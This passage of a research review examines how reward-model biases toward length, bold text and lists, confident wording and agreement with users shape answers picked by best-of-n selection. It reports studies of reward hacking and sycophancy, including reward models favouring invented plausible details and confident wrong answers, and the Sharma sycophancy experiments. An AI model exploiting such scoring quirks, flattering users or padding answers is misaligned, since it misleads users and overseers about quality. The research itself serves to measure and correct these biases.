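*BiasReducer* reports much worse results on two tests where style and quality conflict. The first, RM-Bench-Hard, contains the RM-Bench items where the correct answer has the plainer style. Five unedited reward models scored between 45% and 60% on it, where guessing would give 50%. The second test uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, selected for a conflict between style and preference. Four of the five models scored between 20% and 36%. Guessing would give about 50% here too, so these models were relying on cues that favored the wrong answer. The test doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in an ordinary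 candidate pool.

The preference for length has reversed in some newer models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model expand correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They then tested whether reward models scored each version above a wrong solution. An older reward model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution more often when it was long. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was long, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and may have overcorrected.

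All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested sometimes favoured agreement with a mistaken user. The researchers used only questions where the reward model had scored the correct answer highest, and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, at 63%, but a much newer model reached 58%.

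### Confident wording

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers attached different confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher score, whether the answer was originally the good or the bad one.

Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is ..." with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Scoring the direct version higher is reasonable when the answer is correct. When the answer is wrong, the hedged version is better because it warns the reader, yet all five reward models scored the direct one higher, even on questions where they couldn't identify the correct answer. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

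Some expressions of doubt can raise the score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified several suspicious preferences in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. The model favoured assertive wording, such as "should expect" instead of "can expect", and precise statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence". A numerical range can make an answer seem more expert even if nothing supports the numbers, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" may just make it seem weak. Fein and colleagues didn't test RM-Mistral-7B, so it is unclear whether a single reward model would treat the two kinds of doubt differently.

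### Searching for unsuspected traits

Matched-pair tests can only cover traits that someone has thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model examine sampled answers and their scores and propose traits that might raise the score. They used other language models to add each trait to answers or remove it, then kept the most promising proposals and generated variations on them. They counted a trait as a bias if the reward model favoured it and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not.

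They applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model in the JudgeBiasBench table. Of the 17 final candidates, 10 held up on new prompts. The strangest was putting three spaces between words, which raised the reward on questions about the assistant's political opinions. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one sampled answer led the language model to propose spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces. Only the versions with extra spaces raised the score.

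More worryingly, adding invented but plausible details to answers to questions about events that never happened raised the reward by an average of 2.5 points. The judge preferred the detailed version only 16% of the time, whereas a 2.5-point lead corresponds, under the Bradley-Terry formula, to a 92% chance that a person would prefer it.

Some preferences depend on the type of prompt. Of seven formatting traits, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text on a broad mixture of prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists on requests for how-to guides. An average over all prompts could miss a preference that has a large effect on some of them.

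Plausible explanations of a score often fail when tested. He et al. trained a language model to explain why one answer outscored another, then added the proposed trait to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Even after the model was trained on the results of such tests, fewer than half of its proposals changed both scores in the expected direction. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied their search to the preference data in RewardBench 2 and found that length thresholds, numbers of list items and formatting markers predicted the preferred answer. They didn't edit the answers to test these features, so the result describes the data and may not apply to any particular reward model.

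### When the preference is reasonable

Longer answers often cover more, and numbered steps are often easier to follow, so a reward model that scores them higher may be right to do so. Some of the preferences that He and colleagues found in RM-Mistral-7B look sensible, such as favoring answers that address the question directly or break a procedure into steps.

Matched pairs address part of this objection by keeping the content as similar as possible. If an answer wins only because it covers more, the advantage should disappear when both versions cover the same points. But a list can make the same content more useful, so a win rate above 50% isn't necessarily a mistake. For a human baseline, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three votes on each of 100 pairs per trait and compared the majority with the choices of four reward models.

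People largely shared the reward models' preference for structure. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. For sycophancy, the models and people chose the agreeable version about equally often, but often on different prompts, so they disagreed on roughly 40% of individual pairs.

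The two versions in a pair usually differ in more than the intended trait. Deleting bold markers is easy, but lengthening an answer means writing new text. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the longer version of a sentence about exercise adds a daily duration, resistance training and cortisol. It is more technical and more specific, and it uses "may" where the original states that exercise helps. The researchers tried to reduce unintended differences by rewriting twice, first to add the trait and then to remove it. Both versions then reflect the rewriting model's tendencies, but this doesn't remove changes in content that come with the trait.

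Fein and colleagues found that reward models score an answer slightly higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Such a resemblance is hard to edit in isolation because it can't be deleted the way an emoji can.

Matched pairs also leave out the features that tend to accompany a trait in a real candidate pool, such as the extra facts, headings or mistakes in long answers. A reward model could therefore score long and short answers equally in the test and still select long answers from a real pool. Most matched pairs start from ordinary answers, so they may not show how the trait affects scores among the very high-scoring answers that win at large n.

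## Response length

Matched pairs can show that a reward model prefers longer answers, but measuring how much longer the selected answers become requires real candidate pools. The few published measurements suggest that length grows mostly at small n. Beyond n = 16, the average length changes little, and the choice of reward model matters much more than pool size.

### From 16 candidates to 256

In *BiasReducer*'s best-of-n experiment, two small language models answered prompts from Chatbot Arena, and RM-Mistral-7B selected from pools of 16, 64 and 256 answers. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each selected answer from 1 to 10 and judged whether it was needlessly verbose, meaning substantially longer than the request warranted.

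The researchers then repeated the selection on the same pools with an edited reward model. RM-Mistral-7B computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal representation of an answer. The edit changes only the weights in this sum, so that the score depends less on superficial traits such as length, formatting and confidence.

| Base policy | n | Words, original | Words, edited | Quality, original | Quality, edited | Verbose, original | Verbose, edited |
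|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 246 | 221 | 4.84 | 4.97 | 65% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 253 | 220 | 4.82 | 4.85 | 64% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 265 | 228 | 4.96 | 4.97 | 65% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 263 | 225 | 4.16 | 4.39 | 70% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 263 | 218 | 4.54 | 4.58 | 72% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 267 | 225 | 4.43 | 4.49 | 74% | 62% |

With the original reward model, increasing n 16-fold added 19 words (8%) to Qwen3-4B's selected answers and 4 words (under 2%) to Llama-3.2-3B's. The results have no error bars, and a 4-word difference could easily be due to chance. The share of verbose answers stayed the same for Qwen3-4B and rose by 4 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B.

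The experiment has no average for n = 1, so the total drift is unknown. The formula for a jointly normal trait and reward gives a rough estimate. It makes drift proportional to the expected maximum of n normal draws, which is 1.77 at n = 16 and 2.83 at n = 256. Under this formula, Qwen3-4B's growth of 19 words between n = 16 and n = 256 would mean that its answers had already grown by about 32 words at n = 16, from an ordinary average of about 214. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same calculation gives about 7 words of growth by n = 16. The growth by n = 16 would be larger for both models if length rises with reward among ordinary answers but levels off among the best ones.

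In a separate reinforcement learning experiment in the same paper, the two models averaged 274 and 301 words before any training, longer than any average in the table. If the prompts and sampling settings were comparable, best-of-16 would have shortened the answers. The prompts and settings may well have differed, but this result leaves it uncertain whether answers get longer or shorter between n = 1 and n = 16.

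The comparison between the two reward models doesn't have this problem, because both selected from identical pools. The original model's selections were 25 to 45 words longer than the edited model's, and their quality ratings were slightly lower in all six comparisons. Some of the length therefore comes from the scoring, without any improvement the judge could detect. More than half of the edited model's selections were still needlessly verbose, so much of the verbosity comes from the base policies.

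The gap of 25 to 45 words only approximates the original model's preference for length. The edit combines corrections for up to four traits, and removing a preference for heavy formatting could also shorten the selected answers. If the correction for length overshoots, the edited model would favour short answers and the gap would overstate the original preference.

### Larger changes at small n

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for testing methods that learn from human feedback, reports that answers from its base policy, a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, averaged 278 characters. Best-of-16 raised the average to 570.

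Selection may not explain all of this increase. The researchers sampled the baseline answers at temperature 0.7 and the best-of-n candidates at temperature 1, so the candidates may have been longer, or more varied in length, before selection. The increase is also large under the joint-normal formula. With a correlation of 0.5 between length and reward, the formula requires answers to the same prompt to have a standard deviation of about 330 characters, which is more than the average baseline length. The formula is only a rough check because real lengths have a long upper tail. A run at n = 1 and temperature 1 would have shown how much of the increase came from selection.

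Starting length may help explain why answers grew so much in *AlpacaFarm* and so little in *BiasReducer*. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that an uncorrected reward model's scores rise with length only up to roughly 100 tokens and then flatten. *AlpacaFarm*'s baseline answers had around 70 tokens, assuming about four characters per token, so a longer candidate could still gain from its length. Answers of 250 words, as in *BiasReducer*, are already well past 100 tokens. But the two experiments used different reward models, and the flattening point may vary between them.

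Length can also level off at a smaller n. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran best-of-n on answers from Gemma-2-9b-it, using a reward model that compares two answers. The selected answers averaged 3,072 characters at n = 8 and 2,992 at n = 64, a fall of 3%.

They also trained a second reward model on the same preference data plus extra pairs that included answers to other prompts. In these pairs, an answer to the right prompt always beats an answer to the wrong one, and two answers to the wrong prompt tie. A reward model that only counted words would get many of the extra pairs wrong. With this second model, the selected answers averaged 1,770 characters at both n = 8 and n = 64. The ordinary reward model's selections were 74% longer at n = 8, and their length barely changed at n = 64. The 74% gap also shows that some reward models still favour length far beyond 100 tokens.

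Training on selected answers can carry the difference in length over to the trained model. Liu and colleagues had each reward model pick the best and worst of five answers, then trained Gemma-2-9b-it directly on those pairs. The trained models' answers averaged 2,416 characters with the ordinary reward model and 1,723 with the second. If the training method in *BOND* imitated best-of-n perfectly, the trained model's answers would have the same average length as the selected ones.

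### Correlation across prompts and within them

Many papers report a correlation between length and reward instead of running best-of-n. This correlation is easy to misread if the researchers pooled answers to different prompts. In this invented example, a reward model scores three answers to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Words in each answer | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10, 20, 30 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 |
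| How do I change a tyre? | 200, 210, 220 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 |

For each prompt separately, the correlation between length and score is −1, so best-of-3 returns the shortest answer in each pool, which is 10 words long for the first prompt and 200 for the second. Across all six answers, the correlation is 0.97, which could be mistaken for a very strong preference for length.

The pooled figure mixes two things:

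pooled covariance = average covariance within a prompt + covariance of the prompts' averages.

The second term is positive here because the tyre question has longer answers and higher scores. It doesn't affect selection and depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Adding 4 points to every score for the France question would move the pooled correlation from 0.97 to almost −1 without changing which answers win.

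*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and reward over 4,000 sampled outputs. Fein and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.37 for an AllenAI reward model on the answers in RewardBench 2. Both results are pooled, so neither is enough to predict how length changes with n.

*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The reward model preferred the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters, 7.5% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 4,969. The researchers concluded that length wasn't the dominant factor in the reward model's choices.

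That conclusion is fair, but the preference for longer answers isn't negligible. If length and reward are jointly normal within each prompt, choosing the longest of five answers 30.8% of the time implies a within-prompt correlation of about 0.28, slightly lower than the pooled figure. The chosen answers were only a little longer, probably because the five answers to a prompt tended to be similar in length. The same reward model could add far more length with a base policy whose answers vary more in length.

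In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the correlation within sets of eight answers to the same prompt. They used three datasets: WebGPT's questions, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a set of dialogues with automatically generated preferences. They also recorded the average length of the longest answer in each set of eight, which is the maximum average length best-of-8 could reach with any reward model.

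| Dataset | Average tokens, one answer | Longest of 8 | Within-prompt correlation | Predicted best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 141 | 0.72 | 130 |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 249 | 0.55 | 228 |
| RLCD | 59 | 117 | 0.67 | 98 |

The last column is calculated, because Singhal and colleagues used these reward models for reinforcement learning and didn't run best-of-8 with them. Under the joint-normal formula, picking the longest answer increases the average length by the spread times the expected maximum, and picking by reward increases it by that amount times the correlation. On WebGPT, best-of-8 should therefore produce 72% of the largest possible increase, or about 30 of the 41 tokens. Reinforcement learning isn't limited to the answers in a pool, and it raised the average length on WebGPT to 230 tokens.

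These high correlations came from preference data that only mildly favoured longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match the preference label for 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. WebGPT's data favoured length the least, yet its reward model's scores correlated with length the most. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had trouble learning from most pairs, and that in the pairs they predicted confidently, the longer answer was usually the preferred one. A weak pattern in the labels can dominate a reward model's scores if it is easier to learn than anything else in the data.

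### Rewards that favour short answers

Best-of-n favours long answers only when the reward does. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisation models on two different rewards, and the summaries got longer with one and shorter with the other. The reward that lengthened them was learned from human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Training on an ensemble of five such reward models doubled the average length, even though the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.

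The other reward measured whether a news article supported the claims in its summary. Training on it made summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the article, so leaving out details is an easy way to score well.

Both results come from reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues also ran best-of-n on the Reddit summaries, but they measured reward, win rates and agreement between reward models, not length. They didn't run best-of-n with the factual reward. Doing so should also favor shorter summaries if those already score higher among the base policy's summaries of the same article. The size of the change may differ, because reinforcement learning can produce summaries that would almost never appear in a candidate pool.

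Best-of-n could also shorten answers to ordinary questions. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were less likely to choose a correct maths solution when it was longer. Best-of-n with one of these models might make maths answers shorter as n grows, although nobody appears to have published how answer length changes with n in this case.

### Judges that also like length

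Extra length can look like an improvement if the reward model and the judge both score longer answers higher. If a larger n adds only padding to the selected answers, the reward model's scores and the judge's win rate both go up. The two measurements then seem to confirm each other, although they share the same bias toward length.

Both people and language models can prefer longer answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, human annotators chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the language models simulating them did so 64% of the time. Some of these choices were no doubt correct, but the preference can have a large effect on comparisons between systems. ChatGPT won 61% of its comparisons when asked to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, it won 89% in a similar evaluation with slightly different simulated annotators.

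Singhal and colleagues' longest-of-8 rule picks the longest of eight answers regardless of quality, which makes it a useful test of length alone. Simulated annotators preferred that answer to a single ordinary one in 57% of comparisons on Stack Exchange, 52% on RLCD and 48% on WebGPT. Only the Stack Exchange result differed significantly from 50%. Length alone can therefore raise a win rate, but not on every kind of prompt, even when the judge prefers longer answers on average.

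Length-controlled win rates try to remove this effect. AlpacaEval fits a logistic regression that predicts the choices of its judge, GPT-4, with length as one of the variables. In simplified form, the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + β·d))),

where d is the difference in length, β is the effect of length on the judge's choice, and q covers everything else. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability this formula gives when d is set to zero. It estimates how often the system would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

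Liu and colleagues report both kinds of win rate against GPT-4 for their two reward models.

| Reward model | n | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| Ordinary | 64 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| With extra pairs | 8 | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| With extra pairs | 64 | 63.0% | 62.8% |

At n = 8, the two reward models' raw win rates differ by 3 points and their length-controlled win rates by 11. Raising n to 64 with the ordinary reward model adds 7.5 points to the raw win rate and 3.7 to the length-controlled one. Average length fell slightly over that range, so the smaller gain can't be just a penalty for longer answers. The correction depends on average length and also on how length and the judge's choices vary from prompt to prompt.

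A length-controlled win rate can also overcorrect. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, and a regression can't easily separate a judge's preference for length from its preference for the extra content. If a question needs a long answer, a comparison at equal length may undervalue the system that gives one. The correction also doesn't address a judge's preference for bold text or lists, which often accompany length.

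*BiasReducer* instead instructed the judge not to raise the quality rating for length alone, and asked about verbosity in a separate prompt. Such an instruction may not completely remove the judge's preference for longer responses. In this experiment, though, the original reward model's selections were 11 to 21% longer than the edited model's and never received a higher average rating, so any remaining preference was too weak to put them ahead.

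## Formatting and confident wording

Bold text adds no words to an answer, so measurements of length can miss a change in formatting. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues counted how often best-of-n answers contained bold text or lists as n grew. Nobody seems to have done the same for confident wording. The existing evidence comes from how reward models score hedged and unhedged versions of an answer, and it is less conclusive than it might appear.

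### Bold text and lists from n = 1 to n = 256

The base policy was Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model from Meta, sampled at temperature 1. The prompts were the 805 in AlpacaEval and about 2,000 from UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues selected responses with four reward models from their injection experiment. The baseline was trained only on the filtered comparisons, and the other three were also trained on injected pairs favouring bold text, lists or both. For the reward model with both biases, they injected twice as many list pairs as bold pairs, because the preference for bold tended to dominate when the numbers were equal.

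The shares of answers with bold text and with lists rose with n for all four reward models. With the reward model trained on both biases, bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% of answers and lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The increases were typically smaller with the baseline. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger increases, since with 805 prompts it would rarely change such a difference by more than 5 percentage points.

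The baseline reward model was trained on data with the formatting filtered out, and its win rate for lists in matched pairs was only 51%. Selecting with it still made lists more common. The likely reason is that lists come with something else it scores highly, perhaps length. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the preferred answers averaged 203 words and the others 155, and long answers have more room for lists. Alternatively, the model may favour lists on some prompts and disfavour them on others, which would average out to about 51%.

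The increases are small given how strongly the reward model with both biases favored formatting. It scored the bold version higher in 83% of matched pairs, yet 48% of the answers selected with it at the end of the range had no bold text. This could happen in at least two ways.

The bonus for bold may be small compared with the other differences between candidates. If every prompt had the same mix of bold and plain answers, and both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an average lead of 0.13 standard deviations for bold answers would produce the whole rise to 51.9% at n = 256. With that lead, a bold answer would outscore a plain one from the same pool only 54% of the time.

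Alternatively, the candidates may differ in formatting on only a few prompts. Suppose they split evenly between bold and plain on 18% of prompts and are all alike on the rest. A reward model that always picked a bold answer when one was available would then raise the share of bold answers by at most 9 points. With a decisive bonus on a few mixed prompts, nearly all of the rise happens by n = 8, whereas with a small bonus on every prompt, only about half happens by then and the rest arrives slowly. Measuring the drift separately for each prompt would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

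The result also depends on a base policy that left many answers without formatting. Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 54% of AlpacaEval answers from Llama-3-8B-it, 87% from Gemma-2-9B-it and 96% from a further-trained version of Gemma. Selecting among that last model's answers could raise the share with bold text by at most 4 percentage points. For a base policy like this, the number of bold phrases per answer would be a better measure than whether there are any.

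### Why selection finds formatting so easily

Answers to the same prompt often differ in formatting, because a few early tokens can determine it. Once an answer opens with a heading or a "1.", the most likely continuation keeps that layout, while another sample with the same facts may use plain paragraphs.

Formatting also requires no knowledge. A model can put a phrase in bold whether or not the phrase is true, but it can't add a fact it doesn't have. If 43% of the answers to a prompt contain bold text, a pool of 8 has a 99% chance of including one. If 1% of the answers contain a useful insight, a pool of 8 has only an 8% chance of including one, and it takes n = 256 to reach 92%. At small n, the reward model can nearly always choose a better-formatted answer but can seldom choose a more insightful one. Zhang and colleagues also say that, in optimisation generally, changing the format is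 usually easier than improving the content.

Formatting should decide the winner most often on easy questions, where nearly every sample is right and the scores are close. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a request to assign a news headline to a category. The preferred and rejected answers are both "Arts & Culture", and differ only in that the preferred one is in bold.

### Useful and decorative structure

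Selecting for formatting may be an improvement if users like it, and people's votes give some evidence that they do. In the Chatbot Arena data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 7.6% of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones, and 38.8% contained lists, compared with 31.7%. These gaps don't isolate the effect of formatting, since stronger models may both format more and write better answers. But people also mostly agreed with reward models about structure in Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs.

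One way to tell useful structure from decoration is to add the formatting to the worse answer without changing its words, as Zhang and colleagues did with the answers about the building's shadow. They got the same reversal on an open-ended question about the last word spoken at the end of the world. GPT-4 preferred an answer that drew on the Book of Revelation and Dostoevsky to one that gave imagined scenarios, until the researchers put the scenarios in a numbered list with bold labels.

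To test whether formatting decided which answer was selected, a researcher can strip the markup from every candidate in the pool and score the plain versions. If the same answer still wins, formatting didn't decide the choice. If a different answer wins, people can compare the two winners in identical formatting. When they prefer the new winner, formatting had kept a better answer from being selected.

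Even when people find the two equally good, the formatting may still have been worth selecting for. To check, the researcher can give some readers a formatted answer and others the same answer in plain text, then ask them to follow the steps or find a figure. If readers of the formatted version are faster or more accurate, the formatting is useful.

Removing markup can lose information. For example, flattening a table can destroy the link between a number and its row, so the plain version needs a sentence that restores it. Reward models may also score stripped text oddly if their training data included few answers in that form.

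### Three ways to measure confidence

Confident wording is harder to count than bold text, and researchers measure at least three different things under that name.

**Hedges** are phrases that weaken a claim, such as "probably" or "I guess". A rating prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the rater to count hedges, refusals to answer and stated confidence scores as signs of uncertainty, and to treat an answer with none of them as confident. The rater then judges whether the confidence fits the answer's correctness. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 out of 5, the lowest rating, if it is confident, and 2 if it expresses doubt.

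**Assertive tone** is the use of words that signal certainty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a list of eleven words and phrases, including "definitely", "sure" and "right", in a reward meant to make a model sound confident. The reward is the share of the list that appears in the answer, up to 0.5. Word lists like this are easy to apply but crude. "I'm not sure that's right" contains two of the eleven, so it scores 0.18, the same as "Yes, definitely". Longer answers also tend to score higher, which is a problem when selection changes length too.

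**Stated confidence** is a number the model gives for how likely its answer is to be right. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, the prompt asks for a score from 0 to 10 after the answer. Researchers can compare these scores with actual accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

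ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If a model always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its calibration error is 0.30. A second measure, AUC, is the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. In this example AUC is 0.5, because the stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

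These traits are distinct from correctness, and selection can push confidence and correctness in opposite directions. In the invented example below, a question has one right answer and one common wrong answer, and the base policy gives each with or without a hedge. The reward model scores right answers higher and subtracts 0.6 points for hedging. The last four columns show how often best-of-n returns each kind of answer.

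| Answer | Score | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, direct | 2.0 | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| Wrong, direct | 1.6 | 25% | 57% | 44% | 4% |
| Right, hedged | 1.4 | 40% | 23% | 0.3% | about 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | 1.0 | 30% | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |

Direct answers go from 30% at n = 1 to 76% at n = 4 and over 99% at n = 16. Accuracy falls from 45% to 42% at n = 4 before rising to 56% and then 96%. It falls at first because direct wrong answers are selected over hedged right ones and are much more common than direct right ones. It recovers only because 5% of answers are both right and direct. If the base policy always hedged when it was right, accuracy would be about 1% at n = 16, and nearly every selected answer would be confidently wrong.

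When Fein and colleagues hedged correct answers, they found that real reward models make the kind of mistake that causes this. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* reports a similar effect for stated confidence. The researchers took pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of better and worse answers, and attached a random confidence score from 0 to 3 to the better answer and from 7 to 10 to the worse one. Both the reward model ArmoRM and a model trained directly on preferences then ranked the worse answer higher substantially more often.

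### What these preferences imply for large n

No published study appears to plot hedging, assertive tone or stated confidence against n. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and finds none that measured confidence in the corrected system's answers. Any account of confident wording at n = 256 is therefore inferred from how reward models score such wording.

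The inference is strongest for short answers. If a question has only a few plausible answers, a large pool will usually contain hedged and direct versions of each. A reward model that consistently penalises hedging will always score the direct version of each answer higher. If the base policy sometimes answers directly, hedging should almost disappear at large n, as it does in the table.

When answers are long, the pool rarely contains a hedged answer and a direct one that are otherwise the same. They usually differ in many other ways, and hedges may come with good qualities as well as bad ones. A weak answer might contain hedges because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and an excellent one because it explains where the evidence is uncertain. He et al. also found that one reward model favoured phrases like "roughly 80–90% confidence", which suggests that some expressions of doubt can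 help an answer's score.

Hedged answers could also be selected more often than direct ones at large n, despite a lower average score, if their scores vary more, as in Yano and colleagues' account of incorrect answers. Suppose half of the candidates hedge and both groups' scores are normally distributed, but the hedged answers' scores average 0.5 standard deviations below the direct answers' and have a 20% larger standard deviation. Hedged answers then make up 41% of the selected answers at n = 16, about 50% at n = 256 and 64% at n = 4,096.

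Stated confidence may have little room to rise. Before any reinforcement learning, the Llama 3 8B model in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* got 12% of GSM8K's maths problems right when answering directly, with a calibration error of 0.86. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, adding these figures gives an average stated confidence of about 98%. Best-of-n could then add at most about 2 points, however large n is. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same calculation gives about 87%, which leaves more room.

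The confidence scores in the test were also far apart. A reward model that rates an answer with a stated confidence of 9 above one with a 2 may rate a 9 and an 8 equally, and best-of-n selection will usually compare scores that close if most candidates state high confidence. Most ordinary prompts don't ask for a confidence score, so any effect on them would have to come through hedges and tone.

Selection could still make calibration worse while leaving average confidence almost unchanged. If a reward model favours high stated confidence as much on wrong answers as on right ones, the confidence stated in the selected answers will be a weaker guide to which are correct, lowering AUC. A study of stated confidence under best-of-n would therefore need to report average confidence, accuracy and AUC at each n, using a single set of pools.

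In *Reward Bias Substitution*, average stated confidence stayed at the base policy's level of about 80% after reinforcement learning on a recent Skywork reward model, and rose only when training included a length penalty. A preference for confident wording in matched pairs may therefore have little effect on stated confidence in practice, at least for some reward models.

Training can also change the preference itself. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* trained an existing reward model further on answers with random confidence scores attached, teaching it to prefer high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. Afterwards it favoured low confidence scores on bad answers, and it ranked answers without attached scores about as well as before. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found something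 similar when rewards depended on whether answers were correct. Models trained with rewards that penalised misplaced confidence more heavily were generally less overconfident, and rewards based on the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness, left one small Qwen model well calibrated.

Best-of-n with a reward model corrected in this way should raise stated confidence on good answers and lower it on bad ones. Average stated confidence could then rise or fall, depending on how many good answers the pools contain.

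## Agreement with the user

Unlike confident wording, sycophancy (seeking the user's approval at the expense of accuracy) has been measured directly several times as n grows. It rose with n in some experiments and fell in others, and in one study it did both with the same reward model.

### Three kinds of sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues measure three kinds of sycophancy under best-of-n.

Feedback sycophancy means changing the tone of feedback to suit the user's opinion of a text. The researchers ask for comments on an argument, a poem or a maths solution, once neutrally, once saying that the user likes the text or wrote it, and once saying that the user dislikes it or didn't write it. GPT-4 judges whether the feedback in each of the last two cases is more positive than in the neutral case. The metric is how often this happens for liked texts minus how often for disliked ones.

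Answer sycophancy occurs when a model changes a factual answer to suit the user's guess. The metric is the change in accuracy when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure".

Mimicry sycophancy is when a model repeats a mistake in the user's question. In the test, the user asks for an analysis of a famous poem but names the wrong poet. An answer counts as sycophantic if it repeats the wrong name and never mentions the right one. The test includes only poems that the model can attribute correctly when asked directly.

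In the last two cases, the sycophantic answer contains or accepts a factual error, so a reward model that scores accurate answers higher should penalize the error. But feedback on an argument can flatter the user without stating anything false.

### Selecting with Claude 2's reward model

In their first experiment, Sharma and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They then selected the highest-scoring answer from pools of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, using the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. That reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

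Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n grew. The researchers report in their summary that feedback sycophancy, which they measured on arguments, rose.

They then repeated the selection, but before each conversation that the reward model scored, they inserted an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. The candidate pools therefore contained answers that were less sycophantic than the ones the reward model selected without this exchange.

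A reward model can favour agreement even when sycophancy falls as n grows. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for agreeing with the user. When the user is wrong, correcting them scores 2 and agreeing scores 1, so selection favours corrections. Without the point for agreement, corrections would lead by 2 points. If other differences between the answers also affect the score, this larger lead would make sycophancy fall further.

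Feedback and mimicry sycophancy both increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, whereas mimicry fell under best-of-n with the same reward model. The two tests also differed in their starting models and mix of prompts. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it during training.

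### Starting from a model with instructions to agree

For the second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, according to how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. In each prompt, the user states one misconception and asks for a comment. They instructed the helpful-only Claude 1.3 to agree with the user and sampled 4,096 answers to each prompt.

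Selecting with Claude 2's reward model made the answers less sycophantic, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers still agreed with the user. An ideal selector that always ranks truthful answers first would have reduced this to about 25%. The reward model with the added request for truthfulness did better than the unmodified one, but not as well as the ideal selector.

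Selection lowered the model's rate of agreement, which started high because the model had been instructed to agree. The 75% is therefore not evidence that best-of-n makes a model more sycophantic. The experiment shows that this reward model removed much less sycophancy than it could have.

The remaining 25% under the ideal selector consists of misconceptions for which none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user. A correction was available for the other 75%, and the reward model chose an agreeing answer in about two thirds of those cases. It may still score corrections higher on average, because in a pool with five corrections and 4,091 endorsements, the best endorsement may outscore all five corrections. The percentages are approximate. If the eight levels are equal in size, the hardest contains about 33 misconceptions, and chance could move the 75% by 15 points either way.

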